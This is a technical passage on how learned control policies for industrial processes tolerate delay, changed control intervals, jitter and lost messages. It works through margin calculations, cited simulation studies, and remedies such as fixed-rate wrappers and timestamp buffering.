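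The crossover frequency explains the PD result. With the vehicle's published linear model and the controller's gains of 6 and 4, the crossover frequency is about 7 radians per second and the phase margin is large, at 94°. This gives a delay margin of 0.23 s, close to the reported value. The derivative term reacts strongly to quick movements even though the vehicle turns slowly towards its setpoint. Rise time is therefore a poor stand-in for crossover frequency when comparing different kinds of controllers.

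The claim that learned controllers are fragile has some basis in how they are trained, because a reward for small errors does not penalize a small delay margin unless the simulator includes delay. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) tests how guaranteeing robustness affects reward in a simulation of a flexible rod on a cart. It compares networks trained with and without a guaranteed *disk margin*, which covers errors in gain and phase that occur together. The guaranteed margin was equivalent to a phase margin of at least 20°. The unconstrained networks earned a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000, the constrained network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500.

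The study did not measure the unconstrained networks' margins, so they may have been decent. Of the last two controllers, the neural network performed better than the linear one with equal guarantees, which counts against the idea that a network must be more fragile. On the present evidence, a strong reaction to fast changes is the best predictor of a small delay margin. Learned controllers are at risk because ordinary training encourages that reaction, and because nobody calculates a margin during training, as a control engineer would during design.

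### How far to trust the figures

The three studies that report delay margins in seconds share an author, Sarhadi, so they do not independently confirm one another. All of their margins come from simulation. The 2025 benchmark also tested its controllers in flight on a small real quadrotor, but it reports no delay margins for those flights.

The studies also leave some doubt about how the margins were calculated. In the journal version of the benchmark, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) state that the margins come from the loop's transfer function, but they don't explain how they obtained a transfer function for a neural network. The reactor simulation ran in steps of 0.1 s, so values such as 1.61 and 1.58 s can't come from adding whole steps of delay until the loop failed. In any case, those two values differ by less than a third of a step, which is too little to rank DDPG above TD3.

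The 2025 preprint says the phase margin in its formula is in degrees, which would make every delay margin 57 times too long without a conversion to radians. The reported delay margins appear to include that conversion. A rise time of 3.9 s implies a crossover near 0.56 radians per second, and with LQI's delay margin of 1.70 s this gives a phase margin of about 55°. Without the conversion, the phase margin would be about 1° and the loop would have oscillated badly, but LQI did not overshoot. Tavakkoli and colleagues' formula divides the phase margin by the loop's gain at crossover, which is always 1. This looks like a misprint for the crossover frequency.

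For each learned controller, the benchmark reports the highest-reward run of five training runs. It measures how rise time and overshoot varied between runs on the underwater vehicle, but not how the delay margin varied. It also uses the same LQI cost weights on every plant instead of tuning them for each. Different weights would have changed both LQI's speed and its delay margin.

The margins in seconds also do not carry over directly to a process plant. The simulated reactor has lags of about 0.5 and 0.4 s, and no dead time. If every part of that loop were slowed until the longer lag was 100 s, as on the heated stream, even TD-MPC2's margin would grow to about 143 s, far more than the 9 s budget or the analyser's 90 s. The same scaling would turn the 2024 study's margins into 85, 55 and 8 s, so the least tolerant controller would fail with the thermometer's 9 s and all three would fail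 with the analyser's 90 s. A plant with its own dead time would tolerate less added delay at the same controller gain.

Sarhadi's rule of thumb avoids this problem by requiring a delay margin of at least about 10% of the rise time. An older textbook rule, which he considers too weak for today's short sampling intervals, requires only that the margin exceed one sampling interval. The 0.08 s controller fails both rules. Sarhadi's two PD controllers fail the 10% rule, so classical design doesn't guarantee a comfortable margin.

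### A margin for a neural network

A more basic objection is that phase margin belongs to linear systems, and a neural network is not linear. Wafi (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that one cannot evaluate a linear margin by substituting the network for the controller in the formula. One can instead use the network's *linearization*, the linear controller that matches its response to very small changes around one steady operating point. The resulting margin holds only for small disturbances near that point.

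Tavakkoli and colleagues concede that frequency-domain margins may not apply to learned controllers, and suggest increasing the delay by hand until the loop fails. Sarhadi likewise recommends adding delay at the plant's input. Adding delay works for any policy because it requires only a simulator, not a formula for the network. If the simulator already uses the policy's real control interval, the engineer should compare the added delay with the 4 s of mismatch in the heated stream's budget rather than the full 9 s.

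The delay a policy tolerates still depends on the size of the disturbance used to test it. A policy for the heated stream might act like the PI controller with a gain of 2.5 when the error is small and with a gain of 5 when it is large. With 20 s of added delay, which lies between the two margins of 42.8 and 11.4 s, a small disturbance dies away, but a large one can set off an oscillation that grows until the valve reaches its limits and then continues at a steady size. An engineer who tried only small setpoint changes would approve this policy. Conversely, a policy that reacts most sharply near the setpoint can settle into a small, permanent oscillation there.

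Delay margins can depend strongly on test conditions. In a harder test of the underwater vehicle, Agyei and colleagues used a larger setpoint change, limited the rudder's angle and speed, and added rudder dynamics that were absent from training, along with a disturbance and noise. PPO's delay margin hardly changed, going from 0.38 to 0.37 s, but DDPG's fell from 0.35 to 0.16 s, TD3's from 0.32 to 0.11 s and TD-MPC2's from 0.42 to 0.22 s. At low frequencies the added rudder dynamics act like a delay of about 0.05 s, so they probably account for only part of these drops.

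LQI, which had the largest margin in the easy test, became unstable in the hard one. The reported cause is windup, in which the integral term keeps growing while the rudder is at its limit. LQI's large delay margin for small movements therefore gave no protection once the rudder saturated. Yet in Sarhadi's own hard test, with a 20° turn and similar limits, DDPG's margin stayed at 0.41 s. The effect of a larger disturbance is evidently hard to predict without testing it, and the relevant margin for a plant is the smallest one found across the conditions it will operate in.

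The existing mathematical guarantees for neural networks greatly reduce performance or don't directly cover delay. Junnarkar and colleagues' certificate covers a phase shift of 20°, which would correspond to 14 s of delay in a linear loop with the heated stream's crossover frequency of 0.025 radians per second. Converting it to seconds is harder for a neural network, because even a short delay shifts the phase by more than 20° at high enough frequencies.

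Wafi gives a stability test that covers delay for plants that are stable without control. The test limits how much the policy's action may change for a given change in the plant's state, and a policy that passes keeps the loop stable under any constant delay. On the heated stream, a policy passes only if it moves the valve by less than one percentage point for each point of temperature. Because it must also do without an integral term, such a policy would remove less than half of a lasting disturbance. Wafi calls the condition conservative, and ordinary training does not enforce it. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, finds that most learning methods designed for delayed systems still have no formal guarantee of stability, so injecting delay remains the usual way to find out how much a policy can tolerate.

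## Running a policy at a different control interval

Injecting delay shows how a policy copes with late actions when the control interval is the same as in training. On a plant, that interval may change. A policy trained to decide every 10 s may be placed in a DCS module that runs every second because other loops need that rate, or it may have to wait for an analyser that updates once a minute.

A new control interval can change four things. The valve stays in each position for a longer or shorter time. If the policy outputs changes in valve position, the valve moves at a different speed. Inputs that cover a fixed number of steps, such as the last ten readings, span a different length of time. If the network has an internal memory, that memory fades at a different rate. Some of these effects make a shorter interval dangerous, and others make a longer one dangerous.

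### Holding the valve for longer

The level in a tank rises or falls for as long as the inflow and outflow differ, which control engineers call an *integrating* process. Suppose a policy reads the level and sets the outflow so that the level moves towards the setpoint at 0.1 cm per second for every centimetre of error, with no dead time. If the policy could adjust the valve continuously, the error would shrink smoothly with a time constant of 10 s.

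In fact it adjusts the valve once per interval. If the level is 10 cm too high, it falls by 1 cm a second until the next decision. After 5 s it is still 5 cm too high, and the policy halves the speed. If the next decision comes after 15 s, the level is already 5 cm too low. After 25 s it is 15 cm too low, and the next correction takes it to 22.5 cm too high. With an interval of T seconds, each step multiplies the error by

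1 − 0.1 · T

| Interval | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 1 s | 0.9 | smooth approach |
| 5 s | 0.5 | smooth approach |
| 10 s | 0 | setpoint reached in one step |
| 15 s | −0.5 | oscillation that dies away |
| 20 s | −1 | oscillation of constant size |
| 25 s | −1.5 | oscillation that grows |

The policy is the same function in every row. The loop is stable up to an interval of 20 s. The usual rule, that an interval adds half its length in average delay, gives a limit of 31 s, because this loop tolerates 15.7 s of constant delay. The rule holds only when the interval is short compared with the period of the oscillation, and at the 20 s limit a full cycle lasts two intervals.

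Training can use up this room without anyone noticing. If the reward depends only on the error, the best policy for this tank at a 5 s interval removes the whole error in one step, which takes a gain of 0.2 per second. If the interval doubles to 10 s, the factor becomes 1 − 0.2 · 10 = −1, and the policy with the highest possible reward in training would oscillate indefinitely.

Shortening the interval is harmless in this example, since the factor stays between 0 and 1. This is true only because the policy outputs a valve position and uses only the latest reading.

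### Valve moves defined per step

Some policies output a change in valve position instead of the position itself, which prevents sudden jumps. If the largest allowed change is one percentage point per decision, moving the valve from 40% to 60% takes at least 200 s at a 10 s control interval and at least 20 s at a 1 s interval.

The danger is easier to see in the PI-like policy for the heated stream, with its gain of 2.5 and integral time of 100 s. Written as a change per 10 s step, its rule is

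Δu = 2.5 · (e(k) − e(k−1)) + 0.25 · e(k)

where e is the error and 0.25 is the gain times 10 s divided by 100 s. Now run the rule every second with the same numbers. The first term doesn't suffer, because ten small differences add up to the same total as one large one. But the second term now adds a quarter of the error to the valve position ten times in 10 s instead of once. It integrates ten times as fast, as if someone had cut the integral time from 100 s to 10 s.

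On the heated stream, this takes the phase margin from more than 50° to about −20°. The temperature oscillates increasingly widely until the valve reaches its limits. Because a faster scan ordinarily reduces delay and helps stability, an engineer might speed up the module as a precaution, which would cause the fault.

A slower interval instead weakens the integral action. At 60 s the same rule acts as if the integral time were 600 s, so the policy takes far longer to remove a lasting disturbance. An engineer can correct a PI controller by changing the one number that depends on the interval, but a neural network has no separate integral term to correct.

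### Inputs and memories that count steps

A policy that outputs valve positions can still depend on the interval through its inputs. If one input is the sum of the errors at all past steps, that sum grows ten times as fast at 1 s as at 10 s and causes the same problem as the integral term above.

Differences between consecutive readings shrink as the control interval gets shorter. When the temperature rises by 0.02 points a second, the change since the last step is 0.2 points at a 10 s interval and 0.02 points at a 1 s interval. A policy that learned at 10 s to hold the valve back when this input is large will hold it back a tenth as much at 1 s. Sensor noise doesn't shrink with the interval, so it may also mask the true change.

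At a 10 s interval, ten past readings cover 100 s, which matches the tank's lag, but at 1 s they cover only 10 s, half the dead time. An *action buffer*, a list of recent actions included in the policy's input, has the same weakness. At 10 s, a two-action buffer holds exactly the actions whose effect is still in the pipe. At 1 s it holds only two of the twenty such actions, so the policy may repeat a correction that is already on its way to the thermometer.

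A *recurrent* network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. Suppose one of them keeps 90% of its value at each step. It then fades with a time constant of about 95 s at a 10 s interval, which is close to the tank's lag, but only about 9.5 s at a 1 s interval. In the common types of recurrent network, the share that survives also depends on the inputs, so an engineer can't correct for the new interval by rescaling a single constant.

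### Why retraining at a finer interval is not trivial

The policy can be retrained at the new interval, but some training settings are also defined per step. One is the *discount factor*, the number below 1 by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 120 s away keeps 89% of its weight at 10 s steps but only 30% at 1 s steps. On the heated stream, an action has had 63% of its effect after 120 s, so a policy retrained at 1 s steps with the same factor would undervalue most of its actions' effects.

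Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give the correction for a step of δt:

discount per step = γ^δt, reward per step = r · δt

Here γ is the discount over one unit of time and r is the reward per unit of time. In the example, the discount factor for 1 s steps is 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999. The same rule applies to longer steps. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) hold each action for k steps and use γ^k in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*.

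Shortening the control interval causes a problem that is harder to fix in algorithms that learn how good each action is. *Q-learning* estimates, for each state and action, the total future reward from taking that action for one step and following the policy afterwards, then picks the action with the highest estimate. A single action has less effect when the step is shorter. On the heated stream, opening the valve by an extra 10 points for 10 s eventually raises the reading by at most 0.95 points, while doing so for 1 s raises it by 0.1 points. The differences between the estimates for different actions shrink in proportion to the step, but the network's errors stay about the same size. Once the errors exceed the differences, the ranking of actions is mostly wrong.

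*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) proposed learning the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action per unit of time, which doesn't vanish as the time step shrinks. On a simple simulated control problem, this method was only slightly faster than Q-learning when steps were long and there was no noise, but more than 100,000 times faster when steps were short or noise was present. *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (Harmon, Baird and Klopf) found that the method converged at every step length in a simulated pursuit game, whereas Q-learning failed to converge as the steps became short.

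Tallec and colleagues proved that in continuous time the Q-learning estimates contain no information about actions. In their tests on simulated benchmark tasks, the performance of deep Q-learning and DDPG (one of the algorithms in the delay margin benchmark above) collapsed at small time steps. A neural-network version of Baird's method performed much better. *continuous rl*, Tallec's summary of the work, lists three things that must change with the time step: the scale of the network's outputs, the learning rates and the exploration noise. The noise matters because independent random actions tend to cancel out. Averaged over 10 s, noise redrawn every second is about a third as strong as noise drawn once and held. The paper leaves open whether PPO and similar algorithms have the same weakness.

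Recent papers still report this difficulty. *Bridging Discrete and Continuous RL* (2025) calls sensitivity to the step size a major challenge, and *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) again derives the shrinking difference between actions. According to *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026), very small steps weaken the learning signal and make training sensitive to noise, while large steps miss what happens between decisions.

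Learning with shorter steps also takes more data. The simulated reactor's 50,000 training steps covered two weeks of plant time at 25 s, but would cover only 14 hours at 1 s. An experiment in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Baird's kind of rescaling doesn't remove the need for more data. Its method keeps the differences between actions at full size, and was tested on a small mathematical problem where the best achievable value is 2. With 2,000 samples, the learned policy fell short by 0.003 on average at a step of 0.02 time units, and by 0.817 at a step of 0.0001. A policy that ignored the future fell short by only 0.011. With 10,000 samples, a step of 0.3 gave the best result of those tested.

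The shortest interval the DCS allows is therefore a poor default for training. Metelli and colleagues show that the loss from a longer interval depends on how fast the system responds to actions, and that a slowly changing system may gain almost nothing from frequent decisions. Longer intervals do more harm in fast systems. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) retrained several controllers on a task outside process control with decisions every 128 ms instead of every 32 ms. The paper's method kept most of its performance, but the others lost considerably more.

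### Cart-pole policies away from their training interval

Two 2026 experiments changed the control interval after training without changing the policy. Both used the cart-pole, a standard simulated task in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The cart-pole differs from a process plant because the pole falls within about a second without control, whereas the heated stream settles by itself. The simulations also have no dead time.

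Both experiments compare ordinary discrete-time learning with PhiBE, a method that uses the same coarse data. PhiBE calculates how fast the state was changing in each recorded transition and uses that rate in an equation for continuous control. The goal is to find the policy that would be best if the controller could act at every instant.

Zhu (2026), in *PhiBE-Q-Learning*, trained both methods on the same 2,000 transitions, with each force held for 0.2 s, then ran the learned policies for 100 episodes at each of three intervals: 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 s. An episode ended when the pole was horizontal or after 10 s. Yao and colleagues used a harder version of the task, in which an episode also ends when the pole tilts by 12° or the cart leaves its track. They collected 8,000 transitions at an interval of 0.1215 s for each of 30 random seeds, and ran every policy from 45 starting states for up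 to 12.15 s. They tested the policies at the training interval and at a tenth, a twentieth, a fiftieth and a hundredth of it. The table gives the mean survival time in seconds.

| Experiment and method | Training interval | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhu, ordinary Q-learning | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Zhu, PhiBE | 0.88 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Yao and colleagues, ordinary method | 5.37 | below 9.44 | 3.19 |
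| Yao and colleagues, PhiBE | 1.23 | 9.44 | 8.87 |

In Zhu's experiment, PhiBE failed in every episode at the training interval and in none at the two shorter intervals, while Q-learning failed in every episode at all of them. In the harder experiment, PhiBE still failed in 52.1% of episodes at a tenth of the training interval and in 61.9% at a hundredth, so shortening the interval beyond a tenth did not reduce failures.

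All these policies choose a force from the current state alone, without increments, histories or memory, so the only thing that changed was how long the cart held each force. That change alone reversed the ranking. At the training interval, the ordinary method kept the pole up longer in both experiments. Yao and colleagues' ordinary policy had adapted to pushes of 0.1215 s and lost about 40% of its survival time when they became a hundred times shorter. PhiBE was designed for continuous control and performed worst at the interval its data came from. For a plant, the interval that matters is the one assumed in the training calculations, which may differ from the one in the data log.

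The size of the effect is less certain. Zhu's 100 episodes differ only in their starting states and share one set of training data, so the perfect score might not hold with another data set. Both experiments use simple functions with 30 to 246 adjustable weights per data set, rather than deep networks. In the harder experiment, a discount factor of 0.5447 per step limited planning to roughly 0.2 s ahead, which may have worsened the performance of both methods.

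### A penicillin simulation at twice the interval

A test closer to industrial practice gave a more reassuring result. In *Robust Predictable Control (RPC) for Optimizing Fed-Batch Penicillin Production* (2025), Simethy, Bauer and colleagues trained a policy on IndPenSim, an industrial fermenter simulator that its developers had validated with historical plant data. A fixed recipe runs the first 70 hours of each 230-hour batch, and the policy then makes a decision every hour for the remaining 160. It receives nine measurements and sets the flows of sugar, oil, water and air, the vessel pressure, and the setpoint of a PI controller for phenylacetic acid, an ingredient of penicillin. An earlier study had used 12-minute steps, but Simethy, Bauer and colleagues chose hourly steps to shorten training.

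The researchers then ran the same policy with a decision every two hours, without retraining it. Across 26 starting concentrations of phenylacetic acid, it produced higher and more consistent yields than with hourly decisions. One test batch exceeded the viscosity limit and ended early with hourly decisions, but ran to completion with two-hourly ones.

Several features of the set-up probably made the policy tolerant of the longer interval. Fermentation is slow, so holding an action for another hour changes little within a 160-hour run. The policy outputs flows and setpoints rather than changes to them, so halving the number of decisions doesn't halve the speed of its adjustments. Its inputs are current measurements and don't include a count of past steps. PI controllers handle the faster variables, as they do under any supervisory policy. The learning algorithm, RPC, may also have contributed,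 because it limits how much information the policy takes from its measurements and rewards it for reaching predictable states. Simethy and colleagues didn't test these features one at a time.

The higher yield does not show that the policy itself works better at two-hour intervals, because changing the interval also changed how the plant operated. The simulator keeps the vessel's discharge valve open or closed for a whole action interval, depending on whether the vessel is about to overflow. With two-hour intervals, discharges came later, which left more volume for growth and kept the broth in the vessel longer. Simethy and colleagues also suggest that the hourly policy acted again before its previous action had taken full effect. A run with two-hourly decisions and an hourly discharge check would separate the two explanations.

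The test only doubled the control interval and did not shorten it, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform if run every few minutes. Comparable tests in process control are hard to find. The case that policies on chemical plants tolerate a changed interval currently rests on this one simulation and the general argument that slow processes are less sensitive to timing.

### Converting a policy to another interval

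If a policy outputs changes in valve position, the DCS can treat them as speeds. A move of one point every 10 s becomes 0.1 points a second, which the DCS multiplies by the time since the last decision. The inputs need the same conversion. If an engineer runs the PI-like policy for the heated stream every second and rescales only its output, the integral term is correct, but the gain on the difference between readings falls from 2.5 to 0.25. This gain didn't need rescaling, because ten one-second differences already add up to the same change as one 10 s difference. The phase margin drops to about 26°, less than half its original value. Both terms are correct if the change in error also enters the policy as a rate.

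*ODE Policy* (2026) applies the idea to robots. Its network outputs a direction and speed of movement at each point, and a separate calculation turns these into commands. After training at 20 commands a second, the same network ran at 40 and 80 a second with success rates of 93.3% and 92.5%. But the policy plans several commands at a time, and each plan still covered 0.4 s at both rates. The test therefore shows that finer commands do no harm, but not that the policy tolerates more frequent feedback. Expressing actions as speeds is also risky at long intervals. If a decision comes after 60 s instead of 10 s, the DCS makes a move six times as large based on one reading, so each move needs a size limit.

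Timestamps solve most of the input problems. The DCS can multiply each error by the time it lasted before adding it to the integral. It can also supply the readings from 10, 20 and 30 s ago instead of the last three readings. Enhanced PID controllers calculate their terms in a similar way. Rates of change need more care, because dividing by a short time amplifies noise. If each reading has random noise of 0.1 points, a rate from two readings 1 s apart has noise of 0.14 points a second, seven times the true rate of 0.02 in the earlier example. Over 10 s the noise is 0.014. The rate should therefore still be calculated over 10 s even if the policy runs every second. Even with timestamps, a recurrent network's memory still advances once per decision, and the valve holds its position for just as long.

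The best action depends on how long it will be held. On the integrating tank, halving the error at every step takes a gain of 0.1 per second at a 5 s interval but only 0.02 at 25 s. A policy can learn this if the interval is one of its inputs and varies during training. In *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate* (Wang and Beltrame, 2024), the policy also chooses the length of its next step, along with the force to apply. Its inputs include the length and force of the previous step, since the same force has different results at different rates. In a toy simulation of an object steering around an obstacle, this policy earned more reward and finished sooner than fixed-rate ones. The robot policy in *TARC* (2025) similarly outputs an action and the number of steps to hold it.

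On a DCS, the engineer usually sets the interval, so the policy would receive it as an input rather than choose it. The policy needs the length of time the valve will hold its next position, but if the interval is irregular, only the length of the last one is available. Nothing in training ensures that a network behaves sensibly at intervals outside its training range. Where the policy does choose the interval, *TARC* notes that longer holds mean longer periods without feedback, and on a plant a disturbance can arrive during one of them.

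The least invasive option is a fixed-rate wrapper, a small piece of DCS logic that calls the policy at its training interval regardless of the surrounding module's scan interval. If the module runs every second, the wrapper calls a 10 s policy on every tenth run and holds the output in between. Increments, histories and memory then work as they did in training. The wrapper should measure elapsed time instead of counting runs. Otherwise, changing the module's scan interval from 1 s to 5 s would silently change the policy's interval from 10 s to 50 s.

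Faster control can continue underneath the wrapper. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a robot arm on which a policy sends position setpoints 50 times a second to a conventional controller running at 1,000 times a second, much as a supervisory policy sends setpoints to PID loops. Without such a loop, holding the policy's output constant between decisions may not be good enough even at the training interval. In *Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (2025), a policy making 200 decisions a second on a real robot was unusable because holding its outputs constant caused vibrations. The researchers fixed this by calculating how the network's output would change with small changes in its inputs, and adjusting the motors accordingly 40,000 times a second. On the heated stream, the DCS could similarly close the valve by 2.5 points for each point the temperature rises between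 two decisions. The calculation is valid only close to the last reading, and the robot study leaves open whether it works where the dynamics change abruptly.

A wrapper can slow a policy down to its training interval but can't speed it up. If readings reach the policy for the integrating tank only every 25 s, its oscillations will grow whatever the wrapper does. The remedy is a lower gain, which for a neural network normally means retraining at 25 s.

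## Jitter, variable latency and lost messages

A fixed-rate wrapper makes the policy decide at regular intervals but does not affect how long messages take. Suppose the policy on the heated stream decides every 5 s and its latency alternates between 1 s and 5 s. The mean is 3 s, the same as the constant latency in the earlier example. With a constant 3 s, every valve position lasts 5 s. With the alternating latency, actions sent at 0, 5, 10 and 15 s reach the valve at 1, 10, 11 and 20 s, so successive positions last 9 s, 1 s and 9 s. Half of the policy's actions therefore have little effect, and the other half last nearly twice as long as in training.

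*The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control* (Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2004) splits such a latency into a constant part, L, which is the shortest latency, and the jitter, J, which is the longest latency minus the shortest. Here L is 1 s and J is 4 s. *Jitter Considerations for Worst-Case Performance* defines jitter as the difference between one delay and the next. A latency that rises gradually from 1 s to 9 s over an hour has a jitter of 8 s by the first definition and almost none by the second. The stability calculations in this section use the first definition.

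### Six decisions with unreliable readings

Readings can arrive as irregularly as actions. In the timeline below, the DCS sends the temperature every 5 s as a percentage of the thermometer's range. The temperature rises steadily by 0.5 percentage points between messages. The policy also decides every 5 s and treats the last reading to arrive as the current one. The reading sent at 15 s never arrives.

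| Decision at | Arrived since last decision | Reading used | Its age | True value |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 s | sent at 0 s | 60.0 | 5 s | 60.5 |
| 10 s | nothing | 60.0 | 10 s | 61.0 |
| 15 s | sent at 10 s | 61.0 | 5 s | 61.5 |
| 20 s | sent at 5 s | 60.5 | 15 s | 62.0 |
| 25 s | nothing | 60.5 | 20 s | 62.5 |
| 30 s | sent at 20 s and 25 s | 62.5 | 5 s | 63.0 |

At 20 s, an old reading has arrived after a newer one, so the temperature seems to have dropped by 0.5 points. The proportional term of the PI-like policy, with a gain of 2.5, opens the steam valve by 1.25 points when it should have closed the valve by the same amount. At 30 s, two readings have arrived in a burst, and the same term closes the valve by 5 points in a single step.

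OPC UA clients and servers usually communicate over TCP, which resends lost messages and delivers everything in order. On such a connection, messages to a policy would mostly arrive in bursts after pauses. Other connections can lose messages permanently, which *Stability of Networked Control Systems* treats as a separate problem from delay. If a policy keeps using the last reading, each loss makes that reading one interval older, so three losses in a row add 15 s at the 5 s interval used here.

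Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, tested the effect of out-of-order observations on a simulated inverted pendulum. They trained the same learning algorithm twice, once with observations in the order they arrived and once in the order they were measured. Arrival order led to worse performance and less stable training, and the gap widened as the longest delay rose from 5 to 20 steps. On a plant, the policy's computer can prevent this fault by using timestamps to discard any reading older than the last one it used.

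### Why the mean delay does not settle stability

Mazenc and Malisoff prove in *On Average Values of Time-Varying Delays and a New Representation of Systems* that replacing a varying delay with its mean and calculating the phase margin as before can give the wrong answer. Their example behaves like a weight on a frictionless spring, with a weak extra force that depends on where the weight was some time ago. The delay switches between zero and three quarters of a cycle, with a mean of three eighths.

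The delay switches between zero and three quarters of a cycle. At zero delay the force only weakens the spring slightly, and at three quarters of a cycle it pushes in the direction of movement, so the oscillation grows however fast the delay switches. With a constant delay of three eighths of a cycle, the force would oppose the movement and the oscillation would die away.

One of the two delays in that example would be unstable on its own. Louisell (2001) gives a more troubling case, in which every constant delay in the range is safe:

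dx/dt = −x(t) − 1.5 · x(t − h)

This equation describes a tank with a lag of one time unit and a proportional controller with a gain of 1.5. The loop is stable for every constant delay h from 0 to 2.05, but a delay that varies within this range can make x grow without limit. A constant delay only postpones each correction, while a varying delay can also prolong one correction and cut another short, as the alternating latency did with the valve.

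Mathematicians chose these patterns to cause instability, and ordinary network traffic is unlikely to reproduce them. Lincoln's *A Simple Stability Criterion for Control Systems with Varying Delays* concludes that random delays are not much worse for stability than a fixed delay equal to the longest one. The reasoning relies on an approximate test at a single frequency, but it supports using the longest delay rather than the mean as a first estimate.

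A simulator's time step can also hide instability caused by variable latency. Madrid and Silva, in *Sampling-Induced Dynamics in Networked Control Systems with Stochastic Delay*, simulated a plant with a proportional controller and found that random delays caused irregular oscillations. The loop looked stable with a time step of 0.02 s, but the same kind of delay made it unstable with a step of 0.005 s. They attribute this to the coarse step smoothing out the variation in delay. Their model also rounds delays down to whole steps, which may have shortened them. A process simulator that advances 5 or 10 s at a time can't represent a latency of 1 to 4 s unless its developer subdivides the step.

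### The jitter margin

Cervin and colleagues define the *jitter margin*, Jm(L), as the largest jitter for which stability is guaranteed when the constant part of the latency is L. The latency may follow any pattern between L and L + Jm(L). A loop is therefore stable if

Jm(L) > J

In one example, a PID controller that ran every 10 ms had a delay margin of 7.8 ms but a calculated jitter margin of at most 3.7 ms. That loop is stable with a constant delay of 7 ms, but its stability is not guaranteed if the latency varies between 0 and 7 ms.

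The calculation uses a theorem from Kao and Lincoln (2004), in *Simple Stability Criteria for Systems with Time-Varying Delays*. When the control interval is short compared with the loop's response and the constant part is already included in the dead time, the condition simplifies to

J · ω · |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

Here |T(ω)| is the size of the swing in the reading when the setpoint swings with size 1 and frequency ω. On the heated stream with a gain of 2.5, ω · |T(ω)| peaks at about 0.040 for swings with a period of 110 s, so the guaranteed jitter margin is 1/0.040, or about 25 s. The table also gives results for a loop twenty times as fast, with a dead time of 1 s and a lag of 5 s, which is about the speed of some flow and pressure loops.

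| Loop | Controller gain | Delay margin | Guaranteed jitter margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heated stream | 2.5 | 42.8 s | 25 s |
| Heated stream | 5 | 11.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Fast loop | 2.5 | 2.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Fast loop | 5 | 0.57 s | 0.32 s |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop may tolerate more jitter than the table shows. It can't tolerate more than its delay margin, because the latency could stay at its longest value. The true limit for the heated stream with a gain of 2.5 therefore lies between 25 and 42.8 s.

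The theorem covers only linear plants and controllers, because it relies on the frequency response T. For a neural network, an engineer can apply it only to the linearization, with the same limits as for a phase margin. The theorem also assumes that measurements are taken at exactly regular intervals. *Stability and Worst-Case Performance Analysis of Sampled-Data Control Systems* (Cervin, 2012) allows for irregular measurements as well, again for linear systems.

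### Which plants need to worry

Jitter matters little if it is small compared with the dead time. The laboratory gateway described earlier had 22 ms of jitter, which is negligible even for the fast loop.

Wireless office networks vary more. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, sent 100,000 messages from a laptop on a university's WiFi to a server and back, one every 8 ms. Both in the library at lunchtime and in an office after working hours, at least half of the round trips took no more than 8 ms and the slowest took about 390 ms. Ninety-nine percent took no more than 128 ms in the library and no more than 40 ms in the office. The heated stream would easily tolerate these delays, but a jitter of 0.38 s exceeds the guarantee for the fast loop with a gain of 5.

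At remote sites, the constant part of the latency can degrade control more than the jitter. *Wide Area Measurement System-based Low Frequency Oscillation Damping Control through Reinforcement Learning* (Hashmy, Yu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a power grid using one-way delays from the literature, which it lists as 100 to 150 ms for fibre-optic cables and 500 to 700 ms for satellite links. A round trip by satellite would therefore have a constant delay of 1 s and a jitter of 0.4 s. The constant delay alone destabilizes the fast loop at a gain of 5. At a gain of 2.5 the loop remains stable, but its phase margin falls to 21° if the delay stays at its maximum of 1.4 s.

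Overloaded gateways are worse than either. In the Siemens tests described earlier, the reaction time rose from 18 ms to about 4 s when requests queued up. Latency that varies over this range exceeds every margin of the fast loop, but the heated stream would remain stable at both gains.

None of these figures comes from an operating process plant. An engineer can measure a plant's own figures by logging timestamps on its connection, and should include the busiest periods, since the two WiFi recordings had the same median. Late or lost messages matter less for a supervisory policy, because the PID loop keeps running at its normal scan interval when a setpoint is late or lost.

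### Turning random delay into constant delay

If the jitter is too large, the simplest remedy is to hold back the fast messages until all of them are equally late. For readings, this takes five steps:

1. The DCS stamps each reading with the time of measurement.
2. An engineer chooses a fixed age that is at least as long as the longest latency.
3. The policy's computer stores readings in the order of their timestamps as they arrive.
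4. At each decision, it gives the policy the reading that has exactly the chosen age, even if newer ones have arrived.
5. If that reading is missing, it repeats the previous one and records the loss.

With a fixed age of 15 s, the policy in the timeline uses at 20 s the reading taken at 5 s, and at 25 s the reading taken at 10 s, so the temperature rises by 0.5 points as it should. The only remaining problem is the lost reading, which causes a repeated value at 30 s and then a double step at 35 s.

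The DCS can likewise hold each action until a set time. This normally requires the two computers' clocks to agree. Wikman and colleagues avoid the need for synchronized clocks by having the policy return the reading's timestamp with its action, so the equipment next to the plant measures the whole round trip on one clock.

Holding messages back increases the average delay but can still make a loop safer. Suppose the latency on the heated stream varies between 0 and 30 s and the gain is 2.5. The jitter is then 30 s, which exceeds the 25 s for which stability is guaranteed. Holding each message until 30 s have passed removes the jitter and keeps the delay below the 42.8 s margin. The loop is then certainly stable, although with a phase margin of 18° it will oscillate for some time after each disturbance.

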